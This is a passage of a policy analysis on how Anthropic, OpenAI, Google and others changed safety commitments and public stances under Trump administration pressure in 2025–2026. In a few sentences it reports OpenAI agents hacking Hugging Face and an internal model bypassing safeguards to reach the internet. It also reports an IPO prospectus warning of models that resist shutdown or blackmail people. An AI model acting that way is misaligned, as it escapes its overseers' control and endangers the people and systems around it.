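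Anthropic's compliance explains events from mid-June to early September well, but it cannot explain why the White House reopened talks in April, when the company had conceded nothing. The capability of Anthropic's models explains the April talks but does not easily explain the events of June, because Fable was as good at hacking when Lutnick lifted the controls as when he imposed them.

OpenAI's experience suggests that capability and conduct may both have mattered. Capability probably decided which companies officials worried about, since they also held back a model from OpenAI, a friendlier company. But OpenAI's conduct may have earned it gentler treatment, a request rather than the order Anthropic received. Timing may also have mattered, because GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market and officials could ask for a delay, while Anthropic's Fable already had customers.

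Some of the apparent reversals were also the work of different people. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon had different aims, and Trump's political advisers wanted an opponent for the midterms. Anthropic could satisfy one of these groups without winning over the others.

The president's last change of tone came after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. The day before, his administration had still been defending the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in court. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, a Wall Street record, and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Trump told reporters that he had "a lot of respect for Dario", praised the record, and said, "We're going to keep it all in this country." Anthropic was now one of the most valuable companies in America, which gave a president who likes large investments a reason to claim it as a national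 success. It had not made a new concession, revealed a more dangerous model or won a case that week.

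## Whether the companies changed their safety rules or went quiet

Anthropic had abandoned its best-known safety promise before Trump praised its share sale in November 2026. If companies lose independence by accommodating the administration, that should show up in decisions like this one or in a reluctance to criticise the president.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards once a model crossed one. The company was supposed to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training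 AI models", as quoted in CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the hardest safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting a model's weights from theft.

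Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them, though the goals are not "hard commitments". Outside experts will review the Risk Reports in some circumstances and publish their findings, but none of Anthropic's models required this when the policy came out.

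Anthropic still makes two promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Both depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will hold such a model back until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor lacks strong safety measures. That is probably the most likely situation, since Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

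Experts disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, stressed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company was not lowering any existing safeguards. Chris Painter of METR thought Anthropic was shifting into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk could not keep up with the models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned commitments that people had relied on. These views are compatible, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but promised less about future models.

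### Competition explains the change better than the Pentagon does

Anthropic announced the new policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Gizmodo wrote in *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* that it was "hard not to read the change in that light", though Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the policy and the ultimatum were unrelated.

Little besides the timing connects Hegseth's demand to Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The limits Hegseth wanted removed were in the company's usage terms, while the Responsible Scaling Policy mostly governs how Anthropic develops and releases its models. Dropping the promise therefore gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for, and Amodei publicly refused his demand two days later. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also thought military pressure was not the reason for the change, according to SouthGATV's *Anthropic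 ditches its core safety promise*.

Holden Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, so he began months before Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon turned difficult in autumn 2025. In a personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

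The administration did contribute indirectly. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its safety rules, including "an anti-regulatory political climate". Another was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. The third was that a single company could not meet some of the requirements for future models. RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

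If Congress had required every developer to pause under the same conditions, Anthropic would have had much less reason to drop its own promise to pause. But a company that had opposed Trump on everything would have faced the same competitors and the same lack of federal rules, so this is not the loss of independence that critics of accommodation describe. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. A week before the change, Amodei had acknowledged how hard it was to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

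Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring, after the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Version 3.1 made clear that the company could still pause whenever it chose. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, a change Anthropic said would make the threshold match the real danger more closely. At least the two April revisions did not weaken the policy.

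Government pressure is easier to see in private agreements than in published frameworks. By mid-February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary-user guardrails for Pentagon work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic's June promises to the Commerce Department are another example, although officials were then asking for more safeguards.

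### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI loosened its rules for competitive reasons in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did. Its revised Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks, lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's main risk categories and left it to other policies.

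OpenAI was on good terms with the administration at the time, and there is no sign that officials asked for either change. The two companies had very different relationships with Trump but arrived at similar rules, which suggests that competition mattered more than either relationship. The shared political climate could also have affected both companies.

Google DeepMind mostly added to its equivalent, the Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2025 it introduced a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and paid more attention to models that might resist being corrected or shut down. Early in 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expressed concerns similar to Amodei's about whether any one company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

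Google's change to its AI principles is better evidence for the critics. In February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration, the company deleted a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That removed an obstacle to the classified Pentagon work it accepted the following year. But Google began returning to military work well before Trump's second term, and won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. It might have dropped the pledge under a different president, though perhaps not as soon.

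### Who disagreed in public

| Date | Company | What it publicly disagreed with |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | xAI (Musk) | Trump's budget bill |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | H20 chip sales to China; the ban on state AI laws |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | The same two policies |
| 26 February 2026 | Anthropic | The "all lawful uses" clause |
| Days after 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic's blacklisting |
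| March 2026 | Anthropic and Microsoft | The blacklisting, in court |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic | Export controls on its models |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI | The process that limited GPT-5.6's release |
| July 2026 | Microsoft | Regulating AI without clear rules |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI | The lack of mandatory national safety rules |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI and xAI | The pace of AI development |
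| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Chip exports and the lack of binding federal rules |

Neither Meta nor Google appears in the table. Google's Hassabis proposed an oversight body for AI, and Sacks attacked the idea, but Hassabis was not criticising a policy. Both companies had tried hard to please the president, so their record fits the theory that accommodation makes companies quieter.

OpenAI and xAI fit this pattern less well. OpenAI's leaders gave Trump money and praise, but the company criticised his administration several times in 2026. xAI's Elon Musk gave far more and quarrelled with the president more loudly than anyone. Microsoft disagreed with the administration less often than Anthropic did, but it took the unusual step of supporting a competitor against the government in court.

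The companies' objections differ more clearly in subject than in number. OpenAI and Microsoft mostly objected to how officials treated AI companies, which affected their own business. Anthropic objected to that too, but it had opposed chip sales and the ban on state laws before the government acted against it. Those positions show that Anthropic was willing to disagree, but they don't show that it acted without self-interest, because they may also have helped it commercially.

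Most of the other companies' objections also came after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. If the blacklisting was meant to frighten competitors into silence, it did not work on OpenAI or Microsoft. It may have worked on Google or Meta, but a list of public statements cannot show that. If Google's executives had complaints about the administration but kept quiet, while Meta's had none, the two companies would have identical public records, even though only Google would have lost independence. A company may also have objected privately and been heard, or softened a statement before publishing it, and the list would not show either.

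### The calls to slow down

In 2025 OpenAI offered only voluntary testing. Its agents then hacked Hugging Face, which made it harder to argue that companies could manage the risks without outside help. By 9 September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, so its earlier closeness to the administration evidently did not stop it from changing its position.

Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed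 out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Trump dismissed such fears as a hoax and mocked Amodei on Truth Social as a "perfect little angel", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Altman and Musk had endorsed Amodei's message, but the president's ridicule and the White House memo that month were aimed at Amodei. Perhaps Altman and Musk could disagree with less backlash because they had been friendlier to the administration. But Amodei had also started the argument, and his company had given tens of millions of dollars to a political group opposing the administration's position on state laws.

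On 30 November, after Democrats had won Congress, both companies renewed their calls. Amodei asked for legislation that would require developers to assess risks before each training run as well as before release, and give the government the power to halt a model that was too dangerous. He also wanted Congress to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to develop successors, in order to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

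Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic began with a voluntary 14-day version. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the period Amodei wanted Congress to require. The difference is consistent with his argument that there are limits to what a company can do alone, though the shorter period also placed a fairly light burden on Anthropic.

Anthropic gave up more by delaying its next model for six weeks. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to security and safety work and was transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. Kaplan had said in February that stopping would not help anyone, yet nine months later Anthropic paused its main training run, though no law required it and no competitor had promised to do the same. A short delay may be compatible with his argument, because Anthropic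 could expect to stay near the frontier. The delay also suggests that the company was still willing to wait after removing its formal commitment.

OpenAI had halted most training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. The company said the pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own delay.

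In their November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit in stages, after showing adequate safeguards for the next stage. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison hard. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, OpenAI did not explain what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

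OpenAI therefore asked less of the administration in November than it had in September. The November essay did not commit OpenAI to supporting any particular law, so a White House that dislikes regulation could accept almost everything in it. Amodei had backed three bills to tighten chip exports and asked for powers that Trump opposed.

The election probably made speaking up safer. The Business Times noted that Democratic victories and public concern had made safety legislation more likely, and a company that annoyed Trump could now hope for support from congressional leaders. But Anthropic had also spoken up when the politics were less favourable. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June, days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if competitors agreed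 and someone could enforce it.

### What Anthropic told investors about speaking out

In its share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its views on AI safety had attracted "criticism from influential political figures" and might continue to. It did not name Trump. It said this could lead to investigations, enforcement that similar competitors did not face, worse treatment in government contracts, and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also said that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

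Companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show how likely retaliation is. The statement about advocacy is also not a binding promise. Still, Anthropic chose not to hint that it would be quieter about politics, though it could easily have done so to reassure investors.

The prospectus also shows that federal agencies provided less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. SpaceX, by contrast, told its investors that good relationships with federal agencies were critical to its business. Anthropic was more worried that officials' hostility would put off its private customers. It warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead them to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, whoever won in court, according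 to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

New shareholders could not easily make the company go quiet either. According to Mowshowitz, a special share gives Anthropic's founders collectively 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so investors who disliked Amodei's essays could not outvote him and the other founders.

Critics were more concerned about what Anthropic said about AI itself. Mowshowitz complained that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. But about 93 of its 335 pages covered risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation.

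Mowshowitz's stronger complaint was that Anthropic was playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety. He read the prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week delay. If Mowshowitz read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic had told investors it would do less for safety than it went on to do.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made the more serious charge when he left Anthropic in September that both companies were rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He thinks frank warnings do not excuse a company that keeps building what it warns about. His criticism has little to do with Trump, since Anthropic could say everything it believes about Trump's policies and still be moving too fast.

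Anthropic's quarrels with Washington also had commercial benefits. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported in June that most of them had improved the company's reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. But the article warned that it would be hard to sell shares while Fable 5, one of the company's main products, was off the market. Fable 5 was back by November, and the sale went ahead.

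Investors did not seem to mind Amodei's renewed call for regulation. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their $83 offer price, rose 16 percent to $106.45 on the day of his November essay, though a stockbroker also recommended them that day and they joined a widely followed MSCI index.
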